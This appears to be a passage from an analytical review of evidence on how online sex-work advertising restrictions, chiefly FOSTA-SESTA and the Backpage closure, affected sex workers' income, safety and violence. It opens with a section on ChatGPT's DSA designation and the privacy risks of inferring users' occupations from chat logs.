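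On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must therefore assess several kinds of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, as the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports. The obligations begin in January 2027, and approved researchers will be able to request data about these risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, caution that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and that it is unsettled how far the rules apply to ordinary chats. Researchers could start by requesting refusal rates by subject, which would not require data on anyone's occupation.

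### The danger of guessing occupations

A company could try to infer its users' occupations from their conversations. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how well a language model could infer other personal details from chat histories. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users directly stated details such as their age, gender or religion. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

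The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical subjects as a sign that the user was a man, and it misidentified half of the women as men. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella didn't test occupation, but a model used to identify sex workers could make similar mistakes. It might label a novelist or a sexual-health nurse as a sex worker, and miss a sex worker who uses the chatbot only for tax returns.

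Even a fairly accurate model would mislabel many people, because most users are not sex workers. Suppose one user in 1,000 sells sex, and a model correctly labels 90% of sex workers but also labels 1% of everyone else as sex workers. Among 100,000 users, it would label 90 sex workers and 999 other people, so only about 8% of the labeled users would be sex workers.

These labels would also distort the measurement. The model would probably identify sex workers by their questions about sex, clients and advertising, which are also the questions most likely to be refused. The labelled group would therefore have a high refusal rate partly because of how its members were identified.

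The labels could also put people at risk. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* reports that governments made 75 requests for the content of users' accounts from July to December 2025, and that OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them. That is very few for a service of ChatGPT's size. But the labels would create a list of probable sex workers that authorities could request or a hacker could steal, and it would include many people who have never sold sex.

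Asking people to volunteer their data is safer. Zaman and Garimella's participants exported their histories and filled in a survey about themselves, and a similar study could ask about occupation. The same experiment shows that removing names from the histories would not be enough to protect participants. Software on each participant's computer could instead count requests and refusals by topic and send researchers only the totals.

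Such a study could include people banned by a company, who would be missing from its later logs. Anthropic, for example, lets users with banned personal accounts log in to export their data. Volunteers would still differ from other workers, and those with the most to fear from exposure would be the least likely to take part.

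## FOSTA-SESTA: what city-level data show about displacement and violence

Company logs don't identify sex workers, so nobody can yet use them to track what happens to sex workers after a refusal. There is more data on an earlier restriction of online content, the 2018 US law FOSTA-SESTA, which made websites liable for facilitating prostitution or sex trafficking. The two largest American outlets for commercial sex advertising closed at about the same time. Economists have since compared crime and advertising across US cities to find out whether the market shrank or moved, and whether women became less safe.

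### What the law changed

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It blocks state prosecutions and private lawsuits, but not federal criminal charges. FOSTA-SESTA removed this protection in sex trafficking cases.

The law also made it a federal felony to run an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person" (Kokotakis, *DC Circuit Court Upholds but Narrows FOSTA*, 2023). The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributes to sex trafficking. People injured by these aggravated offences can sue for damages.

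US law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or a person under 18. The new crime also covers the prostitution of consenting adults. It applies to people who run websites, not to sex workers who advertise on them.

Supporters of FOSTA-SESTA mainly wanted to stop Backpage, a classified-advertising site that dominated the market. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) describes the evidence against it. A 2017 Senate investigation found that Backpage knowingly hosted advertisements for trafficking victims, some of which described the person for sale as "teen" or "school girl". A national centre for missing children reported that public tips about suspected child sex trafficking rose by 846% from 2010 to 2014, and that three-quarters of them concerned Backpage. The site's size explains some of that share.

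Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) adds that supporters expected the law to help police and prosecutors pursue such websites. Senator John McCain said that existing law had protected Backpage from liability. The New Republic called this untrue because prosecutors were already using other laws. Federal prosecutors could indeed charge Backpage without the new law, but McCain was right about civil suits. When trafficking victims sued the site, courts consistently ruled that Section 230 protected it, as Zeng and colleagues note in an earlier draft.

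### Four dates in 2018

The Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018. Two days later, Craigslist removed its personals section, where advertisements for commercial sex far outnumbered ordinary personal ads. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage and charged its founders in a money-laundering case. President Trump signed the bill on 11 April.

Craigslist closed its personals section voluntarily, probably because of the bill. The seizure of Backpage can't have depended on the law, which was not yet in force. Accounts of the law often miss this distinction. Even a recent review of the economic research, *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026), attributes the closure of Backpage to FOSTA-SESTA.

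The government seized Backpage only five days before the president signed FOSTA-SESTA, so monthly data can't separate the effects of the two events. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that nobody could attribute the later changes in the market to one event or the other. Zeng and colleagues likewise say they measured the effect of the two closures, not of the law as a whole. Backpage would have closed even if Congress had rejected the bill, so some of the effects people attribute to FOSTA-SESTA would have happened anyway.

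### Comparing cities by how much they lost

A simple comparison of crime before and after April 2018 would mix the effect of the closures with the effects of everything else that changed that year. Difference-in-differences reduces this problem by comparing the change in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose prostitution arrests fall from 10 to 9 per 100,000 people in a city that relied heavily on Backpage, and from 6 to 4 in a city that barely used it. If arrests in the first city would also have fallen by two without the closure, the estimated effect of the closure is one extra arrest per 100,000 people.

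The method assumes that without the closure, both cities would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the cities followed similar trends before it.

Backpage and Craigslist operated almost everywhere, so no city escaped the closures entirely. Zeng and colleagues instead ranked 153 cities of at least 100,000 people by how heavily they had used the two sites. The average city had about 5,360 sex advertisements a month per 100,000 people, and the range ran from about 430 to 37,000. Their main model has this form:

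outcome = the city's usual level + the nationwide change that month + β × earlier advertisements per 100,000 people × (1 after the closures, 0 before)

β measures how much more the outcome changed for each advertisement a city lost. If the closures made women less safe, female homicides should have risen most in the cities that lost the most advertisements.

The crime figures come from monthly reports to the FBI from 2017 and 2018. Zeng and colleagues used all homicides with female victims and all reported rapes because the reports rarely identify victims as sex workers. Their trafficking figures combine reports from charities, police and the news. A data company supplied advertisement counts for 14 websites, but only from November 2017 to October 2018.

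### Where the advertisements went

Zeng and colleagues first tested the method on the growth of other advertising sites, where they expected an effect. In the months after the closures, cities gained an average of 0.41 advertisements on other sites for each one they lost from Backpage and Craigslist (standard error 0.06). The figure rose from 0.08 in the first month to 0.73 in the seventh, the last in the data. Total advertising and visits to the remaining sites returned almost to their earlier levels within six months.

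Most of this growth was on offshore sites, beyond the reach of US law, where the increase was more than three times that on American sites. Some sites also moved. Zeng and colleagues tracked the registration of nine sites, and the number with US addresses fell from four before the closures to two afterwards. The new sites were easy to find through Google and looked much like the old ones, with advertisements sorted by city.

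When Craigslist removed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, buyers and sellers moved to Backpage. Studies reviewed by Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in other illegal markets. Closing one or two large drug markets or film-piracy sites mostly sent people elsewhere, although action against many sites at once sometimes reduced piracy.

After 2018, no single site replaced Backpage. GAO reports that sellers spread across competing advertising sites, "hobby boards" where buyers review sex workers, and "sugar dating" sites that present the arrangement as a relationship. Traffickers also used social media and dating apps more.

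Advertisement counts probably overstate how fully sex workers recovered. A person who once found enough clients through one ad on Backpage may need to post on four smaller sites, which would raise the count without raising their income. Fraudulent ads may also inflate the counts. GAO's sources reported more spam and scams on advertising sites after the seizure, perhaps because smaller companies could not afford staff to screen ads. The data show that advertising moved, but not that everyone who had advertised moved with it or did as well afterwards.

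### Arrests, trafficking and violence

Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes in the table. They report each estimate as a percentage change, and converting the standard errors the same way gives approximate 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −26% to +41% |
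| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −19% to +26% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

Zeng and colleagues call these null results "precisely estimated", which is reasonable for rape but not for homicide or trafficking. The homicide interval includes both a fall of almost a fifth and a rise of a quarter. When they added cities with 50,000 to 100,000 people, the homicide estimate changed from −1.6% to +8.6%, though it was still not significant.

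Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, reads the first two rows as consistent with reports that police shifted from rescuing trafficking victims to arresting people for prostitution. The directions of the estimates fit that reading, but neither estimate differs significantly from zero, so the data are also consistent with no change in policing. Goldman's title is also too strong, because the data don't rule out a 26% fall in trafficking cases and so can't show that nobody benefited.

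The trafficking figures are also weak because they count only detected cases. According to an FBI document that GAO cites, the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers fell significantly after Backpage closed. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, while foreign sites could take months or years to do so. A drop in reported cases could therefore mean less trafficking or less success in finding it.

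### Why no measured effect doesn't mean no harm

One earlier estimate, which probably misses many cases, put sex workers at 2.7% of female homicide victims. If that figure is right and killings of sex workers doubled after the closures, total female homicides would rise by only 2.7%, which is far too little for this study to detect.

The method would also miss harm that was equally severe in every city. The model subtracts the nationwide change each month because it cannot separate a nationwide effect of the closures from the effects of other nationwide events. If websites deleted the lists of violent clients that sex workers share for fear of prosecution, and this endangered people in Seattle and Cleveland equally, β would not change.

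Some harms don't appear in police data. A sex worker may not report a rape if doing so means admitting to a crime. The outcomes measured also didn't include robbery, threats or lost income. In surveys, however, sex workers have described lost income and more violence after the closures.

Researchers can learn much more by collecting data from sex workers themselves. Shah describes a study of East Java, Indonesia, where one district criminalised sex work almost overnight while neighbouring areas did not. Biological tests showed that the rate of sexually transmitted infections among sex workers rose by 27.3 percentage points, or 58%. The market shrank at first but had returned to its original size five years later. Researchers who measured only the size of the market would have missed the rise in infections.

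### The opening of Craigslist's erotic section

Better-known research on violence examined the arrival of online advertising. Craigslist opened an "erotic services" section in different cities at different times from 2002 and closed it by 2010. *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2017) compared cities where the section had opened with cities where it had not opened yet. Craigslist did not announce the openings in advance. The timing was not random, because Craigslist started with the West Coast and larger cities, but the cities had similar trends in female homicide before the openings.

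Cunningham and colleagues used FBI homicide records from 402 cities between 1995 and 2009. They found no clear effect in the first ten months after an opening. After that, female homicides were 17.4% lower than they would otherwise have been.

This figure came from a model designed for rare events. A simpler model gave a fall of 14.6%. Two others used mathematical transformations to handle the many months in which a city had no female homicides, and the paper converts their results to falls of 1.3% and 1.1%. Those conversions appear mistaken, because they give the absolute change in the homicide rate rather than the percentage change. The average rate was about 0.13 per 100,000 people a month, so the percentage falls would be roughly 11% and 8%.

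Later versions changed the results again. A 2019 draft gave 10% as its main estimate and dropped the 2017 paper's "modest evidence" of a fall in rape. The published version, *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024), reports that female homicides fell by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%. It also discusses how staggered openings can bias the estimates. The usual method partly compares newly affected cities with those affected earlier, which can distort the result if the effect grows over time, as this one seemed to.

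The homicide result has kept the same direction across versions, but its size has changed. The rape result is less certain because it was weak in 2017, absent in 2019 and reappeared in 2024.

### How could a website prevent killings?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the section let people leave street work, find regular clients and screen new ones. They examined this in a 2017 paper using 344,561 client reviews of sex workers from a review website. After the section opened in a city, the number of reviews rose, and the probability that a reviewed sex worker worked without an agency rose by 6.5 percentage points in the first ten months.

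There was less evidence for screening, the explanation that sex workers often give. About 5% of reviews mentioned references or background checks, and this share did not rise after an opening. Reviews of newcomers mentioned screening less often than before. Cunningham and colleagues think many newcomers had come from the street, where they had screened hardly anyone, so even light screening could have been an improvement. The reviews also can't show how many dangerous clients sex workers turned away, because those clients had no visit to review.

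Evidence on whether indoor sex work is safer than outdoor work is mixed. Indoor work may carry less risk on average but still be very dangerous. In an English survey cited by Shah, 44% of outdoor sex workers reported violence from a client, compared with 18% of indoor workers. In a Chicago study, half of women in escort services had experienced forced sex, and 21% had experienced it more than ten times, the same proportion as in street prostitution.

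### The published critique

In *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (2019), Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat rejected the Craigslist finding. They examined the unpublished paper's assumptions and data but did not check its calculations. They consider the sex trade inherently violent and objected to news coverage that used the paper to argue against FOSTA-SESTA.

Their most serious objection is that even preventing every killing of a sex worker would not produce a fall as large as the 2017 paper reported. If sex workers are 2.7% of women killed in the United States, fewer than 100 are killed each year. The 2017 paper calculated that Craigslist prevented about 269 killings a year in its sample of cities alone. For the published estimate of a 12% to 18% fall to come entirely from sex workers, they would have to make up at least that share of female victims, or between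 four and seven times the 2.7% estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the 2.7% figure is at best a lower bound, because police often don't know or record that a victim sold sex. Only 49 of the 31,250 killings in their data are recorded as having a victim who sold sex. Severe undercounting is plausible, but an effect of this size would require police to have missed a great many of these victims. It seems more likely that the true effect is smaller than the published one, or that some other local change contributed to it.

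Feifer and colleagues also argue that homicide was falling nationally, partly because fewer men were killing their partners. A nationwide fall would affect cities with and without the section, so comparing them would remove it. The objection would matter only if partner killings fell faster in cities soon after the section opened there. Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs of this in killings of men, killings of women by acquaintances, and manslaughter, and found no significant change. But some of those estimates were large, so the check is not conclusive.

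Feifer and colleagues are right that a lower homicide rate doesn't establish safety from rape, assault or coercion. The 2017 paper went well beyond its evidence in claiming that Craigslist had created an environment that was "perhaps the safest in history" for female sex workers.

A later study, *Negotiated Safety?* (Tjaden and Makin, 2024), compared measures of public interest in Backpage with female homicide rates in 120 urban areas from 2004 to 2018. Greater interest was associated with fewer female homicides. This agrees with the Craigslist result but is weaker evidence of cause because, unlike the Craigslist section, interest in Backpage did not begin on a set date in each city. Anything that raised internet use and reduced violence in the same places could produce this association.

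### Why an opening and a closure can have different effects

Zeng and colleagues found no rise in homicide after the closures, though one might be expected if opening a site had made women safer. One reason is that the closures did not return the market to its state in 2002. When Craigslist opened its section, some sex workers had few ways to find clients except on the street. By 2018 they had phones, regular clients and experience of advertising online, so a person who lost a Backpage account could search for another site and advertise there without going back to the street.

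Zeng and colleagues also had data for only nine months after the closures. The fall in homicide after Craigslist's openings took about ten months to appear, so an equally slow rise would have begun after their study ended. They consider a delayed effect unlikely because the use of other sites was still growing. That is a good argument if those sites were as safe as the old ones, but nobody has tested whether they were, and a site with more fraud and fewer staff might well be worse for checking clients.

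The two results are also statistically compatible. Reversing a fall of 12% to 18% would mean a rise of about 14% to 22%, which lies within the interval for the closures. Since other sites replaced much of the lost advertising, the expected rise would be smaller and harder to detect. The closure study therefore doesn't refute the Craigslist finding, but we can't infer from that finding that the closures caused any deaths.

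### How prosecutors used the law

Prosecutors rarely brought charges under the new criminal provision in its first three years. GAO found 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled commercial sex platforms, including three about Backpage. Most of the cases relied on older racketeering and money-laundering laws. Reason (2021) reports that five of the six platform prosecutions begun after FOSTA-SESTA passed did not use the new provision.

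The exception was a June 2020 case against the owner of CityXGuide, whom prosecutors charged with the aggravated offence. They had also charged the basic offence in a 2019 Oklahoma case, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. By March 2021, no court had ordered payments to victims under the new provision. One person had sued for damages under it, and a court had dismissed the suit.

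Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was new, could not apply to conduct before April 2018, and was often unnecessary because older laws worked. These explanations are reasonable, but they weaken the argument that prosecutors needed another crime to charge.

The law may have changed companies' behavior despite the low number of prosecutions. Craigslist closed its personals section before anyone could be charged, and other companies may have decided never to host such advertisements. Supporters can fairly count this as deterrence, but a cautious company might also delete lawful material that seems close to illegal. We still don't know whether deterrence reduced trafficking. Shah writes that too little is known about how many trafficking victims appear online to estimate the law's effectiveness.

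### How courts narrowed it

The law's vague verbs, "promote" and "facilitate", were central to the main court challenge. The plaintiffs were the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and two individuals, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, helped to represent them (EFF, *Appellants' Opening Brief*, 2022). An appeals court revived the case after finding that at least two plaintiffs had a right to sue. According to Goldman's *FOSTA Constitutional Challenge Revived*, the majority thought "facilitate" could simply mean "make easier", which is broad enough to worry people who publish safety advice for sex workers.

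A district court upheld the law on 29 March 2022, and the government defended that ruling in its *Appellees' Response Brief* (2022). On 7 July 2023 the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. USA* (2023), finding the law neither too broad nor unconstitutionally vague by reading it narrowly. According to the Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023), the court held that the crime does not cover speech that argues for legalising prostitution or "discusses, educates, or informs about prostitution".

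EFF welcomed the protection this gives sex workers and their advocates, but said the opinion still left online services uncertain about what they may host. Private lawsuits against websites have had mixed results. Goldman's *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It* (2023) lists a win for Reddit and a failed attempt by the video-chat site Omegle to have a suit dismissed under Section 230.

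The 2023 ruling, which read the law more narrowly, came more than five years after the closures. The closure study's crime and advertising data end in 2018, when website operators could not know how broadly the law applied and had reason to assume the broadest reading. After the ruling, a company might safely restore a guide to screening clients, but nobody has measured whether any did.

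## FOSTA-SESTA: what surveys and interviews show about who bore the costs

Surveys and interviews are the main evidence on how individual sex workers fared after the closures. Both show that many people lost income and safety tools after April 2018, but they provide much weaker evidence on whether violence increased.

### Who the researchers reached

Researchers have no list of sex workers from which to draw a random sample, so all of these studies relied on volunteers.

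COYOTE RI, a Rhode Island group of current and former sex workers, trafficking survivors and their allies, opened the earliest survey three days after the president signed FOSTA-SESTA. *The New Virtual Crackdown on Sex Workers' Rights* (Peterson, Robinson and Shih, 2019) reports 262 participants, while COYOTE RI (2024) lists 275. The group ran another survey in 2022, with 248 participants. That survey accepted only people who had worked both before and after the law, so it missed anyone who had left sex work because of the law.

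In *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed 98 people online for the collective Hacking//Hustling. They then worked with Whose Corner Is It Anyway, a support group in western Massachusetts, to interview 38 of its members, most of whom worked on the street. In *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong*, Majic, Ditmore and Li (2024) ran the largest of these surveys that covered the law.

Most survey respondents were women. Eichert interviewed 26 male escorts, and Jones (2022), in *FOSTA*, interviewed 34 escorts who were non-binary or transmasculine (assigned female at birth but masculine in gender).

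| Study | Date | Participants | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYOTE RI | April–May 2018 | 262 or 275 | Social media and sex workers' organisations |
| Blunt and Wolf, online | 2019 | 98 | Twitter and a New York campaign coalition |
| Blunt and Wolf, street | 2019 | 38 | Members of a support group |
| Eichert | 2019 | 26 | San Francisco Bay Area |
| Jones | 2019 | 34 | Direct messages to 109 escorts in several countries |
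| COYOTE RI | July–August 2022 | 248 | Social media and messages to escorts who advertised online |
| Majic and colleagues | January–May 2023 | 440 | Links from sex workers' organisations, with a $20 payment |

### From lost advertisements to greater danger

Backpage was free, and 40% of Blunt and Wolf's online respondents had found more than half their clients there. After April 2018, 81% had difficulty advertising and 46% could not afford an advertisement. Jones found that a basic listing on one of the largest escort sites cost $240 a month in New York in 2019, and a more prominent one cost $445. One escort told Jones that competing on such sites also required professional photographs.

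In COYOTE RI's 2018 survey, 70% of participants reported losing income, as did 82% in its 2022 survey. Among Blunt and Wolf's online respondents, 72.5% said their finances had become less stable.

Losing income can make sex work more dangerous, because someone who needs to pay the rent is less able to turn down a client who seems threatening. In the 2018 survey, 60% of participants said they had taken on potentially violent clients to make ends meet. The share who screened their clients fell from 92% before the law to 63% after it, according to Peterson and colleagues. One participant still tried to screen but said "sometimes I just can't because I truly need the money."

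Screening also became harder for people who could afford to be selective. Websites took down shared lists of dangerous clients, along with services that let a new client name other sex workers as references. Some of the escorts Jones interviewed said new clients had become afraid of the police and reluctant to give identifying details. Escorts also became vaguer in their messages, so they could not agree in advance on what a client wanted.

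Use of lists of dangerous clients seems to have recovered less than advertising did. In COYOTE RI's 2022 survey, the share of participants using at least two lists fell from 68% before the law to 39% right after it, and had risen to only 43% by 2022. The number of advertisements had returned almost to its earlier level within six months. Some of the new lists were less complete because years of warnings had disappeared with the old ones.

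The reported loss of safety tools depends heavily on how researchers asked about it. In COYOTE RI's 2022 survey, 78% said the law had prevented them from using screening measures that made them feel safe. But when Majic and colleagues asked people who knew about the law how they had changed their behaviour, only 22.5% chose "I lost screening tools" from a list. Similarly, 21% of Blunt and Wolf's online respondents could no longer reach online safety resources they had once used. A person might keep their tools but find that clients no longer cooperate, which would explain part of the gap. COYOTE RI's question also named the law as the cause, which may have encouraged people to agree.

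In COYOTE RI's 2022 survey, 11% of participants had turned to street-based work after FOSTA-SESTA, and in Majic and colleagues' survey, 11.9% of those who answered the question had started or returned to it. The two surveys recruited through similar networks, so some people may have answered both.

### The evidence on violence

The most widely quoted figure is that 39% of sex workers suffered more violence. Lane and Olanrewaju, in a 2025 report for the campaign group Fight for the Future, say these workers "experienced more physical and sexual assault after FOSTA." The survey's actual category was an increase in violence from clients or people posing as clients, which included secretly removing a condom. COYOTE RI's report doesn't include the size of the increases or the number of participants who experienced less violence. Without that second number, nobody can calculate whether violence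 rose overall, even among respondents.

Blunt and Wolf also write that violence increased, but their table can't show whether it rose or fell. Of their online respondents, 35 had experienced violence before April 2018 and 32 had experienced it since. These figures aren't comparable because the earlier period covers each person's whole life up to that month, while the later one covers less than two years.

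In Blunt and Wolf's survey, 99% of online respondents said the law did not make them feel safer. That figure includes anyone who felt no change, so it is evidence that the law failed to reassure sex workers, not that 99% were in more danger.

### Access to technology and money

Street-based workers reported much less change than online workers. Only 19% said their finances had become less stable, compared with 72.5% of the online group. Most street-based workers did not know what the law was. About 5% had consistent access to a personal phone over the past year, and 78% had no bank account, so few had depended on Backpage. They kept warnings about dangerous clients on paper or passed them on by word of mouth, and the closures did not affect either.

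The street-based workers were still worse off than the online workers. None described themselves as financially secure, and 38% didn't know when they would next have money. Some may also have faced more competition, since 40% had noticed more people working on the street. Blunt and Wolf call this part of their data "largely inconclusive" because the sample was small and many interviews were incomplete. They also give the sample size as 36, 38 and 41 in different places.

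Online workers who had relied on free sites probably lost the most. Those who couldn't afford a paid listing elsewhere lost their main way of finding clients, while workers who already had one could keep it.

### Gender

Free sites were also more open to transgender and non-binary escorts. Many paid sites listed only women or had no category for trans men, while Backpage and Craigslist did not sort people in ways that excluded them. London, a non-binary escort in the United States, told Jones that the closures left them with three regular clients who knew them only as a woman. London could not find new clients, so they felt unable to start taking testosterone.

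Jones concludes that the law did the most harm to the most marginalised workers. The interviews show how that could happen, but they included no cisgender women, so they can't show who lost more. Majic and colleagues compared groups and found no significant relationship between gender and either losing access to a platform or losing income afterwards.

Male escorts seem to have had an easier alternative. Most of the men Eichert interviewed had suffered some harm, and a few had gone into debt or moved in with friends. But many moved their advertisements to European sites for male escorts, where they could still screen clients. A stranger had broken one man's nose when he worked on the street in the 1990s, but he had later advertised on a Dutch site for a decade without a violent encounter. In COYOTE RI's 2022 survey, men also reported less harm than other participants, but only about 15 men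 answered.

### Disability and race

The table shows how several groups answered COYOTE RI's 2022 survey. The first column includes everyone in the other columns, and one person can belong to several groups.

| | All | Disabled people | People of colour | Survivors of force, fraud or coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of answers | 215–248 | 78–90 | 60–69 | 48–56 |
| Income fell | 82% | 86% | 81% | 81% |
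| More violence from clients | 39% | 53% | 34% | 67% |
| Unstable housing because of the law | 28% | 37% | 40% | 34% |
| Turned to street-based work | 11% | 21% | 12% | 17% |

About the same share of each group lost income, but disabled people were about twice as likely as participants in general to turn to street work. About 31% of the other participants reported more violence, compared with 53% of disabled people. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

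Majic and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this. Among people who had lost access to a platform, 68.5% of disabled workers saw their income drop, compared with 87.7% of workers who did not identify as disabled. The most likely explanation is that many disabled workers had little income to lose, since more than half earned less than $35,000. A person with no savings can lose their home after a small drop in income, so the share of people who lost income is a poor measure of how badly each one suffered.

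Disabled people may also have fewer alternatives. Half of Blunt and Wolf's online respondents had a disability or chronic health condition, and many had chosen sex work because they could set their own hours and rest when they were ill. One had to return to a nine-to-five job that made no allowance for their health. Disabled sex workers who have led their own research describe a problem with the numbers and odd spellings that people often use to hide words about sex work from moderation. Screen readers can't pronounce these properly, so a safety warning written this way may not reach a blind sex worker.

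The results on race are mixed. In the 2022 survey, people of colour were more likely than others to report unstable housing but not more violence. In Majic and colleagues' survey, race did not significantly affect who lost access to platforms or income. After losing access, 74% of people of colour who were not Black felt anxious, watched or less safe, compared with 55% of white people and 49% of Black people. The researchers made more than a dozen such comparisons, so one or two differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The difference in income between disabled and other workers is much less likely to be due to chance.

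These samples are also poorly suited to measuring racial differences. Only two of Blunt and Wolf's 98 online respondents identified as Black, not counting any who chose "mixed race", so their survey can't show whether the law affected Black sex workers more or less than others.

The highest figure in the table, the 67% of survivors who reported more violence, is hard to interpret because COYOTE RI counted people as survivors if they had ever experienced force, fraud or coercion in the sex industry. Someone whom a trafficker first coerced in 2020 would therefore be counted as a survivor because of the same violence they reported as an increase. The figure contradicts any claim that the law protected all survivors, but it can't show that the law put survivors at greater risk than other people.

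### Losses outside the United States

The closures affected people who were breaking no law where they lived. Sex work is decriminalised in New Zealand, but sex workers there lost free American advertising sites such as Backpage when US authorities seized the company. Peterson and colleagues report similar losses in Australia. In Canada, an escort named Luke told Jones that Craigslist had removed its personals section there too.

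Coen, an Indigenous Australian escort, said that clients "dropped straight away" after the sites closed. Visitors from the United States also stopped booking. Coen had already cut their price from 300 to 200 dollars after they stopped working as a woman, so the closures were not the only reason for their lower income. These accounts don't show how many people outside the United States lost work, but they do show that where a website was based mattered more than whether the sex worker's own country allowed the work. The male escorts in San Francisco benefited from this when they moved to European sites.

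### What participatory research adds and distorts

Current and former sex workers helped design most of these surveys, an approach called participatory research. Blunt works as a dominatrix and Wolf is a former sex worker. The partners of Majic and colleagues included sex workers and their organisations in several states, who drafted and revised questions, tested the software and recommended the payment.

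Research run by a community's own organisation can reach people who would not answer a stranger's survey. Whose Corner Is It Anyway turned Blunt and Wolf's online questionnaire into spoken interviews for people without reliable phones, and conducted four of them in Spanish. Its organisers knew their members well enough to warn that the answers probably understated police contact and overstated app use, which an outside researcher would have been unlikely to notice.

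Participatory surveys also cover losses that official data don't record. Majic and colleagues asked people who had lost a payment account, such as PayPal, whether the company had kept their money. Of the 52 who answered, 36 said it had, and only 14 of those had got it back.

But recruiting through trusted networks can bias the results, because people who follow sex workers' organisations are more likely to know about the law and oppose it, and those it hurt most have the strongest reason to answer. A survey's wording can add to this bias. COYOTE RI's *Sex Work in the US After FOSTA* told people at the start that it would measure the law's effect on sex workers and track violence "in the wake of Fosta". Blunt and Wolf instead asked about changes before and after April 2018, because they could not separate the law's effects from those of the Backpage seizure or platforms' existing rules. Their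 wording is more neutral and worth copying.

COYOTE RI's 2022 survey closed on 21 August. On 14 September, the group filed a brief against the law in the appeal that ended with the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling, and cited the survey as evidence of harm (COYOTE RI, 2022). The people who wrote the questions therefore wanted a particular result, though this doesn't make the answers false and the group was open about its aims.

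These findings also depend on memory. People who answered in 2022 had to compare their current work with conditions more than four years earlier, and the pandemic had disrupted the trade in between. Blunt and Wolf found that their respondents blamed the law for things it had not caused. Many thought it had closed Backpage, and some blamed it for account bans that had been happening for years. One person had lost a PayPal account in about 2015, before the law passed.

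Paying participants brings in a wider range of people but also attracts fraud. Majic and colleagues' first round quickly drew 2,850 responses, which they checked for suspicious internet addresses, locations and inconsistent answers. In a second round, they sent single-use links to people who had passed an initial check. The final sample of 440 includes both rounds, so they must have rejected at least 84% of the first-round responses. Without such checks, a survey's sample could consist mostly of people who had never sold sex.

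### Why the surveys and the crime data differ

Zeng and colleagues found no significant effect of the closures on reported rape, female homicide or trafficking across US cities. Of the survey findings, only the reports of greater violence need reconciling with this result, because the city study didn't measure income, housing or screening.

Sex workers may be too small a share of all victims, as they are of homicide victims, for even a large rise in violence against them to show in a city's totals. If so, all of the survey findings could be correct.

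Sex workers may also have stopped reporting violence. In COYOTE RI's 2022 survey, 70% said the law had made them less likely to go to the police after an assault, and only 12 participants had reported any work-related crime since it passed. If assaults rose from 100 to 150 while the share reported fell from 10% to 6%, police would record nine assaults instead of ten. A drop in reporting could hide a rise in rape or robbery but not in killings, which police usually learn about in other ways.

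The third explanation is that the people the law hurt most may have been more likely to answer the surveys. If harmed people were four times as likely to take part, the share reporting more violence would fall from 39% of respondents to about 14% of all sex workers. The same correction would reduce the share who lost income from 82% to about 53%, which is still a majority. Fairly ordinary overrepresentation of harmed people could therefore make the increase in violence much less common than the surveys suggest, but it would have to be extreme to make the loss of income a minor problem.

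Timing probably explains some of the difference too. COYOTE RI's first survey ended six weeks after the law, when other sites had replaced only a small part of the lost advertising. The 2018 figures may therefore accurately describe a crisis that later eased for many people. But among Majic and colleagues' respondents who lost income after losing access to a platform, 31.6% said their income had never recovered.

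Online workers reported much more financial damage than street-based workers did, which is what one would expect if the loss of websites caused much of the damage. Self-selection and faulty memory can't easily explain this difference. A general decline in the trade, or hostility to the law, should have led both groups to report similar losses. But the street sample is too weak to settle the question, and street-based workers may have reported smaller losses because people with almost no money have less to lose.

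Loss of income is therefore the best-supported finding. Loss of screening tools comes next, although estimates of how many people lost them vary widely. An increase in violence is plausible and consistent with the city data, but neither kind of evidence establishes it.

### The proposed federal study

The SAFE SEX Workers Study Act would require the federal government to investigate these questions. Representative Ro Khanna introduced it in 2019, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in early 2020. Both versions were reintroduced in 2022. According to Reason, the House bill had 19 co-sponsors the first time and 13 the second, and neither chamber passed the legislation.

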